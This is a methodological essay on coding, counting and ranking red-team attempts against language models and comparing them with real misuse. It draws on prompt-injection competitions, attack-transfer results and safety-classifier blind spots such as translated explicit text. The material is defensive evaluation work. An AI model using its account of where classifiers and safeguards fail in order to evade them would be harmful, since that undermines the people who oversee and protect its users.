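The analysts should read some attempts themselves before looking at any model output. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) include this step in the workflow in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, which also has people review the model's codes and themes after each stage. They discussed the workflow with 25 software-engineering researchers, who worried about lost context and results that others couldn't reproduce. These concerns are opinions rather than measurements, but an analyst who has read 50 attempts can more easily notice when a summary leaves something out.

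**Blind coding.** Two people code a sample without seeing the model's labels, and the analysts compare the results code by code. A random sample is too small for rare codes, so the coders should also read every attempt that the model labeled with a possible new code. Suppose 60 of 2,000 attempts involve covert monitoring. The model applies that label to 70 attempts and the coders confirm 54, so the model missed six among the other 1,930. A random sample of 200 of those has about an even chance of containing none of the six, so it is better to look for them among the attempts most similar to the confirmed 54.

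To test the titles, the analysts set aside five attempts from each cluster before the model names it. Someone who hasn't seen the clusters then matches the mixed-up attempts to the titles, with "none of these" as an option. If attempts from four different clusters are matched to "privacy and safety concerns", that title is too broad. If nobody can match the monitoring attempts to a title, either the title is wrong or the cluster has no common subject.

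**A second model** from another developer repeats the coding, and people read the attempts on which the two models differ. Jha and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 150 trajectories that the original model had identified as meltdowns, and it agreed on 82% of them. This check could expose false alarms but not meltdowns that the original model had missed, so a red team should also give the second model attempts that the first considered harmless. Agreement between the two models is only modest support for the coding, since they may have learned the same assumptions from similar training data.

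**Planted rare cases.** Someone outside the team writes about ten attempts at a harm that the codebook lacks, such as pressuring an elderly parent to change a will. Half are direct and half use a story, and a few are deliberately ambiguous. The analysts mix them into the 2,000 attempts and track them through each step. If the summaries mention the parent but the attempts end up in ten different clusters, the clustering needs work. If they form a single cluster called "family advice", the naming needs work. The analysts remove the planted attempts before counting anything. Because the author knew what harm to write about, the share recovered is probably higher than for a hazard nobody imagined.

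## Judging importance when groups differ in size

The size of a group depends on what red teamers thought of, what they found easy, what they earned money for and what the organisers asked them to try. It doesn't show how often the harm occurs when people use the system, or how bad it is when it does. If the analysts sorted the groups by size after checking the labels, insults would rank above covert monitoring, because 400 of the 2,000 invented attempts seek insults and 60 seek covert monitoring.

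### Why some groups are large

Sometimes a group of attacks is large because the organisers asked for that kind of attack. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a US pilot in late 2024 whose organisers asked participants to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. A cluster analysis of their attempts would probably find a large group about spoilers, but few people would consider it as important as a group about dangerous food.

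Pay can also affect how often participants repeat an attack. In the instructions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, incentives ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes, partly for the number and speed of successful attacks, which gave participants a good reason to repeat whatever worked. They also offered prizes for being the first to succeed, which rewarded exploration, but only within 44 scenarios that the organisers had written in advance.

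Most of Anthropic's workers in 2022 received a fixed sum per set of conversations, so they also earned more if they worked faster. Ganguli and colleagues think this encouraged the template for insults, which had one blank for a kind of person and another for a first letter. With 20 kinds of people and 26 letters, a worker could make 520 attempts from one idea. This was a sensible response to the pay, but it enlarged the group of insults without adding much information about the model.

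### A few people can make most of the attempts

About 50 of Anthropic's roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. They averaged about 620 attacks each, while the others averaged about 30.

Activity was even more concentrated in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people to plant instructions in emails, web pages and code that AI agents would read. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity but made up only 11% of the participants, a slightly smaller share than Anthropic's prolific workers.

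Dziemian and colleagues also looked for groups of successful attacks that had nearly the same wording and worked in at least three scenarios. They describe five such groups. Four, including the largest with 63 attacks, each came from a single person. The fifth had only 19 attacks but came from nine people, so it is better evidence that attackers arrive at the idea independently. The 63 attacks still deserve attention because they exposed a widespread weakness, together working in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

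The researchers removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario, but an attack with one word changed still counted as new. They recognised that people who kept using the same strategy would distort their counts of strategies. They didn't know the right way to correct for this, so they left the data as they were.

Sign-up numbers can also overstate participation. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes an exercise in which 504 people registered but only 217 took an active part. More than half of those 217 solved at least ten challenges, so the results didn't depend on a handful of enthusiasts.

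Organisers can limit how many of the attempts come from a few people by giving everyone the same amount of time. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people who were each given 45 minutes. They made 82 attempts, or about four each. Nobody could make hundreds of attempts in that time, but an exercise this small is likely to miss rare harms.

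### Counting at most five attempts per person

In the monitoring example, three people made 300 of the 400 insult attempts by filling in a template 100 times each. Another 25 people made the other 100, and 22 people made the 60 monitoring attempts. Apart from the three who used the template, nobody made more than five attempts in either group.

One remedy is to count at most five attempts per person in each group. The three people with the template then contribute 15 attempts instead of 300, so the insult group shrinks from 400 to 115. The monitoring group stays at 60.

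Success rates widen the difference between the two counts. Suppose the assistant complied with 20% of the insult attempts and 50% of the monitoring attempts. Without a cap, there are 80 successful insult attempts and 30 successful monitoring attempts. With a cap of five, there are 23 and 30, so the order reverses even without considering severity.

| Most attempts counted per person | Insults | Successful insults | Monitoring | Successful monitoring |
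|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 400 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 160 | 32 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 115 | 23 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 28 | 6 | 22 | 11 |

The cap of five is arbitrary, so analysts should try several. Here, monitoring has more successes at any cap of 16 or lower. The result depends more on the success rate than on the cap. If 22 of the 60 monitoring attempts succeeded, as the earlier example of coding tactics assumed, the groups would be almost level at a cap of five, with 23 successes against 22. The safest conclusion would then be that neither group is clearly larger.

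It is simpler to weight all of a person's attempts than to choose which five to count. If someone made 100 attempts, each gets a weight of 0.05, so together they count as five. If 20 of the 100 succeeded, those successes count as one. Choosing the five most successful attempts would exaggerate the success rate, while choosing the first five would leave out anything the person learned later.

A cap can't show whether people had an idea independently. If all 22 people had read the same forum post about tracking phones, their attempts would be weaker evidence than if each person had thought of the idea alone. A person with several accounts would also count several times. And if a specialist found a dozen different ways to monitor someone, only five of them would count under the cap, although each might need its own fix. The cap should apply only to counts, and the analysts should still read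 the attempts it leaves out.

To check that prolific workers hadn't distorted their comparisons between models, Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusted for each worker's skill at getting harmful answers, how harmful the worker's stated aim was, and which platform the worker came from. This method is better than a cap for comparing success rates because it uses every attempt, but it doesn't correct the size of a group, so if one worker made 600 attempts to get insults, all 600 would still be counted.

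### Rating severity

Counting people and successes still gives an insult the same weight as a tracked phone, so analysts need a severity scale to compare the harms themselves. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses one for the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms from AI. The scale covers 13 categories of harm, including psychological harm and child sexual exploitation, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". An incident can cause several kinds of harm, so a case of covert monitoring could rate high in one category and low in another.

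A red team can copy the separate ratings but should change the lowest level. In the tracker, "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. Red-team attempts rarely have a victim, so the rater has to imagine what would happen if someone used the answer. The scale therefore needs one entry for "no harm" and another for "can't tell", which the rater should use when they don't know whether a recipe would work.

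A language model assigns the tracker's ratings. MIT reports that the model's ratings agree with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not appeared yet. Severity may also be harder to agree on than category, as it was in Jha and colleagues' test of their taxonomy.

Raters sometimes disagree because they have different cases in mind. One may picture a suspicious husband who reads a few messages and feels foolish, while another pictures a man who uses his wife's location to find and attack her. Raters should record both the typical case and the worst plausible one. They should do this before they see how many attempts each group contains, because a long list can make a harm seem more serious.

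It also matters who the raters are. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. They ask who gets to define bad behaviour by a model, and argue for more attention to people's everyday experience of harm from AI. A woman whose former husband has tracked her phone may well rate covert monitoring higher than an engineer would, and with better evidence.

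### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

A common shortcut is to score frequency and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This is a problem because severity levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Analysts could just as well number the five levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 without changing their order.

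Suppose one of the 2,000 invented attempts asks how to poison a town's water supply. The two numberings then give opposite rankings:

| Group | Frequency | Severity level | Product with levels 1 to 5 | Product with levels 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 5 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Covert monitoring | 2 | 4 | 8 | 60 |
| Poisoning a water supply | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The harms are the same in the last two columns. If the team uses the first set of products, it ranks the water supply last because of a numbering choice that its members may not remember making.

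*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) objects that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent. It cites a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often rated the same incident differently. Its alternative method uses only the order of the severity levels. For each kind of harm, the method measures how the reports are spread along the scale and whether they bunch at a few neighbouring levels. Vei, Giudici and colleagues found that the rankings stayed stable when they added errors to the ratings.

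This avoids invented distances, and it suits a large collection of incidents. It is less useful for a red team looking for new hazards, because a group with one attempt has no spread to measure. A developer also can't learn from a single score for each kind of harm whether the damage is permanent or how many people thought of the attack.

### Keeping the judgments in separate columns

Analysts can avoid most of these problems by leaving the judgments in separate columns and not calculating a total.

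| Group | Distinct people | Success | Severity | Reversibility | Number who could be affected by one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (400 attempts) | 28 | 20% | Low in most cases | Usually reversible | Usually one |
| Covert monitoring (60) | 22 | 50% | High; could lead to violence | Partly; she can remove the tracker, but he has already read the messages | One, or a household |
| Poisoning a water supply (1) | 1 | The assistant complied; experts have yet to check the answer | Extreme | Irreversible for anyone who dies | Thousands |

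Each column needs a note on how the analysts filled it in. For example, the 8,648 successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were about 3% of all attempts but about 13% of the attacks submitted for judging, because participants could try an attack and see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it. If analysts calculated one group's success rate the first way and another's the second, they could easily rank the groups wrongly.

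The table doesn't rank the groups automatically. The insult attacks came from slightly more people, but the monitoring attacks succeeded more often, were more severe and did damage that is harder to undo. Most teams would probably put monitoring first, and anyone who disagrees can see which column to dispute. If the columns were multiplied into single scores of 10 and 8, they would have to reconstruct the reasoning.

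Without a single score, a team can argue indefinitely or decide similar cases differently from month to month. Simple rules solve much of this. For example, a team can send every group at the highest severity level to experts, regardless of the other columns, then rank the rest by severity and break ties by the number of distinct people.

### When one attempt is enough

The request about the water supply should go to an expert on the day someone reads it. Waiting for more examples makes little sense, because the number of attempts has almost no bearing on whether the answer is dangerous. Perhaps only one of the 100 red teamers knew enough to ask the question. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* makes a similar point about agents, noting that one successful exploit can compromise a whole system.

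An attack that rarely succeeds may reveal a deeper weakness than a common one. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on other models. Only 44 came from attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, the fewest for any model. But those attacks worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weaker models rarely worked on the strongest ones.

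The expert has to decide whether the answer is correct and whether it gives an attacker anything they couldn't find in a library book. The red teamer's success rating isn't enough, because the red teamer may not know these things either. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the review has taken an hour or so, and the analysts should still record that someone sought the harm.

Someone should resend the request many times, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks didn't always work a second time, even on the same model. If the assistant gives the dangerous answer on one try in 20, there is still about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not seeing it in 20 more tries, so a few failed repeats are no reason to dismiss the attack. The hazard can be fixed before anyone decides whether it needs its own category.

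### The case for frequency

Developers can't fix everything at once, and there are good reasons to start with common harms. A fix for a common problem helps more people, and a large group supplies enough examples to test whether the fix works. Small harms also add up. If an insult did a hundredth as much damage as a monitoring case but happened a thousand times as often, insults would do ten times as much damage in total. Severity ratings for single events can miss this, and MIT warns that its tracker doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

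Even a low success rate can matter because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, about five of every 1,000 malicious inputs would succeed. The real rate would probably be lower, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, and few real attackers can do that.

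These arguments concern how often a harm occurs in use. The size of a red-team group indicates that frequency only if the red teamers behave like users, which analysts have to check against real traffic. If they do, frequency is a good guide to choosing between groups of similar severity, especially when the damage is minor and reversible. It is a poor guide to irreversible harms, because waiting for them to become common means acting too late.

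The 300 template attempts still show how easily someone can produce insults in bulk. At a 20% success rate, three people obtained 60 insults with almost no thought, and a real harasser could do the same. The analysts can record this in a note beside the group, with one example of the template.

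## Comparing red-team groups with real-world misuse

A red teamer wants to show that a system can fail, while someone who misuses it wants to track a phone or produce a thousand spam pages, usually without being noticed. A red teamer might ask how to track a girlfriend's phone "without her knowing" because those words make the failure obvious to whoever reviews the transcript. A jealous boyfriend has no reason to add them, and may instead ask how location sharing works, then come back a week later because the app has stopped updating.

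Red teamers and real-world misusers also differ in how long they keep going. Many red teamers have only an afternoon, whereas a spammer who finds a prompt that works will use it for as long as the spam makes money.

Red-teamers may not write in the same language as people who misuse models in the real world. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most red-team datasets rely on English prompts, and that harms to migrants or young people may go unexamined if no prompt reflects their lives.

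### The closest studies to a direct comparison

The best test would be to code a red team's attempts on a model and real users' conversations with it, using the same codebook, and compare the results. No published study seems to do this, probably partly because the data is hard to access. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic.

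Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, but with educators instead of red teamers. During an online course, 87 educators built 214 chatbots. They and the other course members tried out many of them, and 36 bots later reached students or staff. A language model used the same codebook to code 713 conversations from the builders and 902 from end users.

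End users used the bots adversarially in 23 combinations of bot and aim, such as getting a particular tutor to write an essay. The builders had tried only six of these (26%), compared with 91% of the routine uses. The largest gap was in bots giving away answers, which made up 38% of failures in end users' conversations and 4% in the builders'. In 92% of these end-user failures, the builders had already told the bot not to give direct answers, but most had never tried to break that rule.

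Nobody had told the teachers to attack their bots, so a trained red team would presumably have covered more than 26%. Also, 23 is a small number of combinations. But the study shows that testers can know about a hazard and still not test for it the way users will.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI researchers with access to user traffic, compared two ways of predicting how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. One used difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other took an unselected sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply.

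For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the replayed conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. The replayed conversations were less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were no better on average than assuming no change, and they underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of 21.

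These results describe model behavior, not user intent, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse. They still suggest that hard prompts are a poor guide to how often users will encounter a problem.

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts in the two benchmarks had an average embedding similarity of 0.19 to each other but only 0.055 to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, and Kaur points out that the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks.

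### What Clio found in Claude's traffic

Clio, which summarises conversations with Claude and clusters the summaries, gives a more direct view of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

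A red team is unlikely to produce a case like this, because one person asking for keywords isn't attacking the model. Coders who read one conversation at a time would also miss it, because the harm is visible only across a group of accounts.

In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role play. Staff also found several accounts through Clio that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in both cases.

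Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Claude gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. The two measures tended to rise together, but each explained only about half of the variation in the other (0.71² is roughly 0.5).

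The clusters where they disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes. They also often flagged harmless résumé advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. Sexual content was already a known category, so the translations pointed to a gap in detection, not a new hazard. A missed flag doesn't mean the user succeeded, because Claude may have refused.

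The 0.71 figure doesn't show that either measure is accurate. The researchers treated Claude's scores as correct for this analysis, so they could not have found a harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

Anthropic also ran Clio after October 2024, when it launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Anthropic had red-teamed the feature but didn't expect to have anticipated every risk. Staff used Clio's clusters to improve safeguards and act against accounts. Tamkin and colleagues give no examples of the harms they found, so this case shows that the monitoring is practical but not that it reveals new hazards.

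The risks anticipated for the 2024 US elections included targeted disinformation and the impersonation of candidates. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also forbid. Reviewing real traffic can correct a team's idea of which misuse is common, at least among the cases the team detects.

Clio can't determine what a user intends. A request for a list of a company's staff could come from a recruiter or a fraudster. Because Clio detects patterns across many conversations, it can miss a single serious request, such as the one about poisoning a water supply. It also covers only Claude's users, who may differ from those of other systems, and provides no data on what they do after the conversation ends.

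Analyzing chats with Clio carries a privacy risk, even though its ordinary runs drop clusters that come from only a few accounts. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted.

### Complaints, incidents and threat reports

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also studies harms from AI, using people's public posts on Reddit. From 5.7 million posts made between January 2025 and June 2026, a language model picked out 575,000 about such harms, though a check of 100 posts found that about 30% of its selections were wrong. The model then extracted topics from the posts, merged similar topics and arranged them in 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

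The researchers compared their taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert taxonomy with 24 subdomains. Theirs fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It had a category for cyberattacks but no mention of weapons development. Some posts were about these subjects, but too few to form categories.

The method makes this likely because it removed the rarest topics before the model drew up the categories. After merging, the researchers had about 43,000 topics, and they gave the model only the 20,000 that appeared in the most posts.

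The Reddit taxonomy includes harms that the expert one lacks. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn, with peaks in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A red team would probably miss this harm because it can occur without an attacker or a bad answer.

Reddit posts are better evidence of what bothers users than of what misusers do. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Covert monitoring could be common and still look rare on Reddit, because a woman whose husband secretly tracks her phone can't post about it until she finds out.

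Incident databases have a similar bias because they rely on people to notice and report harms, but they can still show gaps in a list of harm categories. MIT's AI Incident Tracker took 10 of its 13 categories from an older taxonomy and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have also published threat reports describing misuse they detected and how they responded. A case in such a report is good evidence that someone attempted the misuse outside a test, which a red-team transcript can't provide. But developers choose which of the cases they caught to publish. If the 2026 reports contain more fraud cases than the 2025 reports, fraud may have increased, or detection may have improved. The reports are most useful for checking the codebook. Analysts can try to code every published case, and if a case doesn't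 fit any entry, the codebook may have a gap.

### Coding both sets in the same way

To compare how common each group is in red-teaming and in real use, analysts need a random sample of traffic. If they use only conversations that a classifier has flagged, they will miss whatever the classifier misses, such as translated sexual content. They then code the sample and the red-team attempts with the same version of the codebook. They should hide the red teamers' stated aims, because real users don't supply any, and mix the two sets so that coders don't assume the red-team attempts are malicious and the real conversations are innocent.

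Real requests are often ambiguous, so the coders need an "intent unclear" option. In the monitoring example, suppose the analysts sample 100,000 conversations with the same assistant, and the coders find 1,000 that clearly seek some harm, including 90 that seek covert monitoring. In another 200, the user asks where a relative is without saying whether the relative knows. Monitoring makes up 9% of the harmful conversations if all 200 are innocent, and 24% (290 of 1,200) if none are. The analysts should report both figures.

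If a language model labels the conversations first, people have to confirm its labels. Suppose the model wrongly labels one innocent conversation in 1,000 as covert monitoring. In 100,000 conversations, that adds about 100 false cases, more than the 90 real ones. The same error rate would add only about two false cases to the 2,000 red-team attempts, so a model that seems accurate on red-team data can still produce mostly false cases on real traffic.

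Raw counts mean little because the sets differ in size and most traffic is harmless. Analysts should compare each category's share of the attempts or conversations that seek harm. In these invented figures, all 2,000 red-team attempts sought some harm:

| Category | Red-team attempts | Harmful conversations in traffic | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert monitoring | 60 (3%) | 90 (9%) | Both |
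| Insults | 400 (20%) | 50 (5%) | Both |
| Poisoning a water supply | 1 (0.05%) | 0 | Red teaming only |
| Spam from linked accounts | 0 | 120 (12%) | Use only |

Insults seem four times as common in red teaming as in the traffic, but the earlier cap of five attempts per person reduces them to about 7% of the red-team set (115 of 1,715, if the cap affects no other group). Analysts should apply the same cap to accounts in the traffic, except when looking for coordinated abuse, where repetition is the evidence. To find the spam, they also need to search separately for accounts that make similar requests, because each of the 120 conversations looks innocent on its own.

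Outside researchers seldom have access to user traffic. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets some of them study Claude's usage through Clio, as Annamalai and colleagues report. Researchers can also use public collections of chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which contains chats from 2023 and 2024. The rates of bad behaviour in these answers were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates, but much further off for faults linked to agents.

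Public chats are probably a worse guide to misuse than to model behaviour. WildChat's users agreed to publish their conversations, which would put off anyone planning a crime. Another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains many conversations in which people test a model's limits, and an analyst could easily mistake these for real misuse.

### What each result can mean

Some hazards appear in both red-team attacks and real-world use. If a hazard's share is much higher in real-world use, as with covert monitoring, the next exercise should probably test it more. Wording matters too. If real users rarely say "without her knowing", a test made only of requests containing that phrase won't show how the assistant handles the requests real users make.

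**Found only in red teaming.** There are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| A safeguard stops or discourages people | Look in the records of refused and blocked requests, which the sample may leave out |
| Detection is weak | Add known red-team attempts to the sample, including translated and disguised ones, and see how many the coders find |
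| Few people want it | Look for the same request in threat reports and incidents from other systems |
| The sample is too small | Calculate the highest rate that could plausibly give a count of zero |

If analysts find no requests matching a red-team group in n randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 100,000 conversations, that is 0.003%. An assistant with ten million conversations a day could still receive up to 300 such requests daily, or more if the analysts overlooked some in the sample.

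One company's traffic is also weak evidence that few people want a given kind of help. People who expect a refusal may use an open-weight model, where no developer sees what they ask. The request about the water supply stays on the list in any case because of its severity.

Some harms appear in real-world use but not in red teaming. The red teamers may not have thought of them, or their instructions may have steered them away. Analysts can add these harms to the next exercise. Other harms could not have appeared in the exercise, because one person with one account can't imitate a network of spammers, and an hour-long conversation can't reproduce months of attachment to an AI companion. These harms need a different kind of test, or monitoring after release.

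Some misuse found only in real-world use isn't a hazard in the taxonomy's sense. For example, reselling access to Claude breaks Anthropic's terms, but it isn't clear that this harms anyone else unless the buyers misuse the model. A developer can ban resellers under its terms of service without adding a hazard category for them.

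## Deciding whether a group becomes a new hazard category

Once the analysts in the monitoring example know that 22 people made the 60 attempts and that real users make similar requests, they have to decide what to do with the group. They can start with the questions that Ahmad and colleagues describe at OpenAI: does a policy cover the example, does the example violate it, and if no policy applies, should the developer write one or change the desired behaviour?

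Suppose the invented developer has a rule against helping with crimes. An assistant that tells a husband how to read his wife's messages violates the rule, at least where reading them is illegal. The rule probably doesn't cover a father who wants to check his six-year-old's tablet. The developer could write a policy on parental supervision, or simply decide that the assistant should help and suggest telling the child. Analysts should ask the policy team before concluding that no policy exists. Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers may enforce some policies by monitoring use or acting against accounts, which a single reply wouldn't show.

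The answers determine what the assistant should do. Whether to count covert monitoring separately is another decision, and it needs its own tests.

### Tests for a candidate

Analysts should be able to state a group's harm without naming the tactic. For covert monitoring, they can write that someone tracks a partner's or relative's movements or messages without that person's knowledge. The cluster of screenplays fails this test because, without the fiction, its requests are about a bomb, a drug laboratory and a wife's phone, which have no harm in common.

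Coders who didn't write the definition must also be able to apply it. When two coders first tried the code on the invented set, they agreed on 20 of the 100 attempts that at least one of them had picked. Suppose the team adds boundary rules, and two new coders agree on 50 of the 70 they pick between them. Kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.83, and the team can discuss the 20 remaining disputes one by one. At the earlier level of agreement, any count would depend heavily on who did the coding.

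The evidence should come from several people or methods. Reading the "Other" category, examining disputed attempts and clustering the plain requests can all lead to the monitoring group, but they aren't independent because they draw on the same 2,000 attempts. The 90 conversations from real traffic are better evidence because other people wrote them for their own reasons.

A new category is most useful if it needs a different safeguard or a different team. A filter that looks for home addresses and bank details in answers can prevent many privacy violations, but it won't stop instructions for hiding a tracking app, which contain no personal details. A safeguard against covert monitoring has to depend on whether the person being watched knows about it, and it must still let the assistant help a woman find a tracker on her own phone. The developer may want advice on covert monitoring from people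 who support victims of domestic abuse, but they would have less to say about leaked bank details.

Finally, the harm has to be severe enough to justify the work of adding a category. Covert monitoring meets this requirement, since a man who tracks his former wife can find and attack her. But severity alone isn't enough. Poisoning a water supply is the most serious request in the set, and a category such as "violent crimes" already covers it.

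A group can't become a usable category without a clear harm and a workable boundary, although the developer can still block the dangerous answers. The requirement for several people is easier to waive, at least when the danger is extreme.

How strict the criteria for a new category should be depends on the list. The 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) assesses twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risks. It credits OpenAI and Meta with giving criteria for including a risk, such as that it is plausible, measurable and severe. Covert monitoring would probably not meet such criteria, because it can ruin a family's life without being a catastrophe in the sense these policies use, but it could still belong on a list of harmful content.

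### The case for a subcategory of "Privacy"

A woman whose husband secretly reads her messages has lost privacy, and most people looking for such cases would look under privacy first. Making monitoring a subcategory of privacy would keep the top-level list short and leave last year's headings in place. The team could report one total for privacy and a separate figure for monitoring. It would also avoid giving 3% of the attempts the same prominence as much larger groups.

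The main objection is that the existing definition doesn't fit, because it concerns personal information in the answer. The team would have to widen the parent category before adding the subcategory.

Combined scores are also a problem, because readers often look only at the top level. Suppose a privacy test has 900 prompts asking for personal details, of which the assistant fails 2%, and 100 asking for help monitoring a partner, of which it fails 50%. The combined failure rate is 6.8%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the assistant fails half of the monitoring prompts.

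A separate category seems better here, mainly because the safeguards differ. But a developer could reasonably make the group a subcategory of privacy if it defines privacy broadly, has one team for both problems and usually publishes results by subcategory. It would lose little by doing so, as long as someone checks the subcategory results.

### Other possible outcomes

A group that deserves attention may need something other than a category. Except for the voice problem, these examples are invented.

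| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New category | The harm is distinct and needs its own safeguard | Covert monitoring |
| Subcategory | The parent's definition and safeguards fit, but a separate count would help | Forged payslips, under fraud |
| Wider definition | A sentence or two would close the gap | Partners forced to share their location openly, added to "Covert monitoring" |
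| New tactic entry | The attempts share a method and no particular harm | Requests written as screenplays |
| Product defect | The system malfunctions without anyone seeking harm | A voice assistant that starts imitating the user's voice |
| Watch list | The harm seems distinct, but the evidence is thin | Three attempts by one person to have the assistant pose as a dead relative |
| Rejection | There is no identifiable harm, or an existing entry already fits | Insults beginning with a given letter |

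One finding can require both a fix and further testing. Ahmad and colleagues treat the voice problem found in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o partly as a fault in the user's experience, because the assistant should keep to its preset voices, but they also link it to fraud and impersonation. Even after the fault is fixed, testers still need to check whether somebody can cause it on purpose.

A watch list needs a review date and a condition for promoting an entry to a category, such as a second person making the same request. Without these, it becomes another catch-all like "Other". Stelling and colleagues give extra credit to companies that list risks they don't yet monitor and state precisely what would make them start monitoring those risks.

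Rejections need a written reason too. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, leaves nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considers the research on them immature. Cohere scored only 10% for justifying its exclusions, but outsiders can at least dispute its reason. The same reason would be weak for a red team, because a newly discovered hazard won't have mature research behind it.

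### Too many categories and too few

Using too few categories hides serious failures in averages, as in the privacy test, while using too many leaves each category with too little data. If a team divides 12,000 test prompts among 12 categories, each gets 1,000, and a measured failure rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 60 categories, each gets 200, and the margin grows to about 3 points. Some of the 60 will also look unusually bad by chance, and engineers may waste weeks on them.

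A hazard category can have too few examples to train a classifier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose developers grouped AILuminate's twelve hazards into seven classes for this reason. They also put prompt injection and jailbreaks in a separate taxonomy, so that labeling the method of attack doesn't replace labeling the harm.

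Each extra category also gives coders another definition to learn and more boundaries to argue over. A 21st category could be confused with any of the other 20, though usually only two or three are similar enough for that to happen. A team should be able to say what it would do differently if it had a separate count for the new category. If it can't, a note beside the existing category is enough.

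### Revising the taxonomy

A team that adds a category should give the taxonomy a new version number and keep the old version. The change log should contain both sets of definitions, the date, the reason and the names of those who approved the change. Anyone who publishes a count should state which version they used.

Next comes back-coding. Coders need to reread "Privacy" and "Harassment" as well as "Other", then search the remaining categories for similar requests. If "Privacy" had 150 attempts and "Harassment" 130, the three groups would contain 520 attempts, which would take about 17 hours to read at two minutes each. The counts would change as follows:

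| Code | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 240 | 204 |
| Privacy | 150 | 136 |
| Harassment | 130 | 120 |
| Covert monitoring | No such code | 60 |
| All other codes | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **2,000** |

The assistant is as safe as before, but a chart that didn't adjust for the change of version would show "Other" falling by 15% and "Privacy" by 9%. Success rates can shift too. If 37 of the 150 privacy attempts had succeeded, including 7 of the 14 about monitoring, moving those 14 out of "Privacy" would lower its success rate from 25% to 22%, even though no answers changed. To compare years fairly, the team has to code both with the same version.

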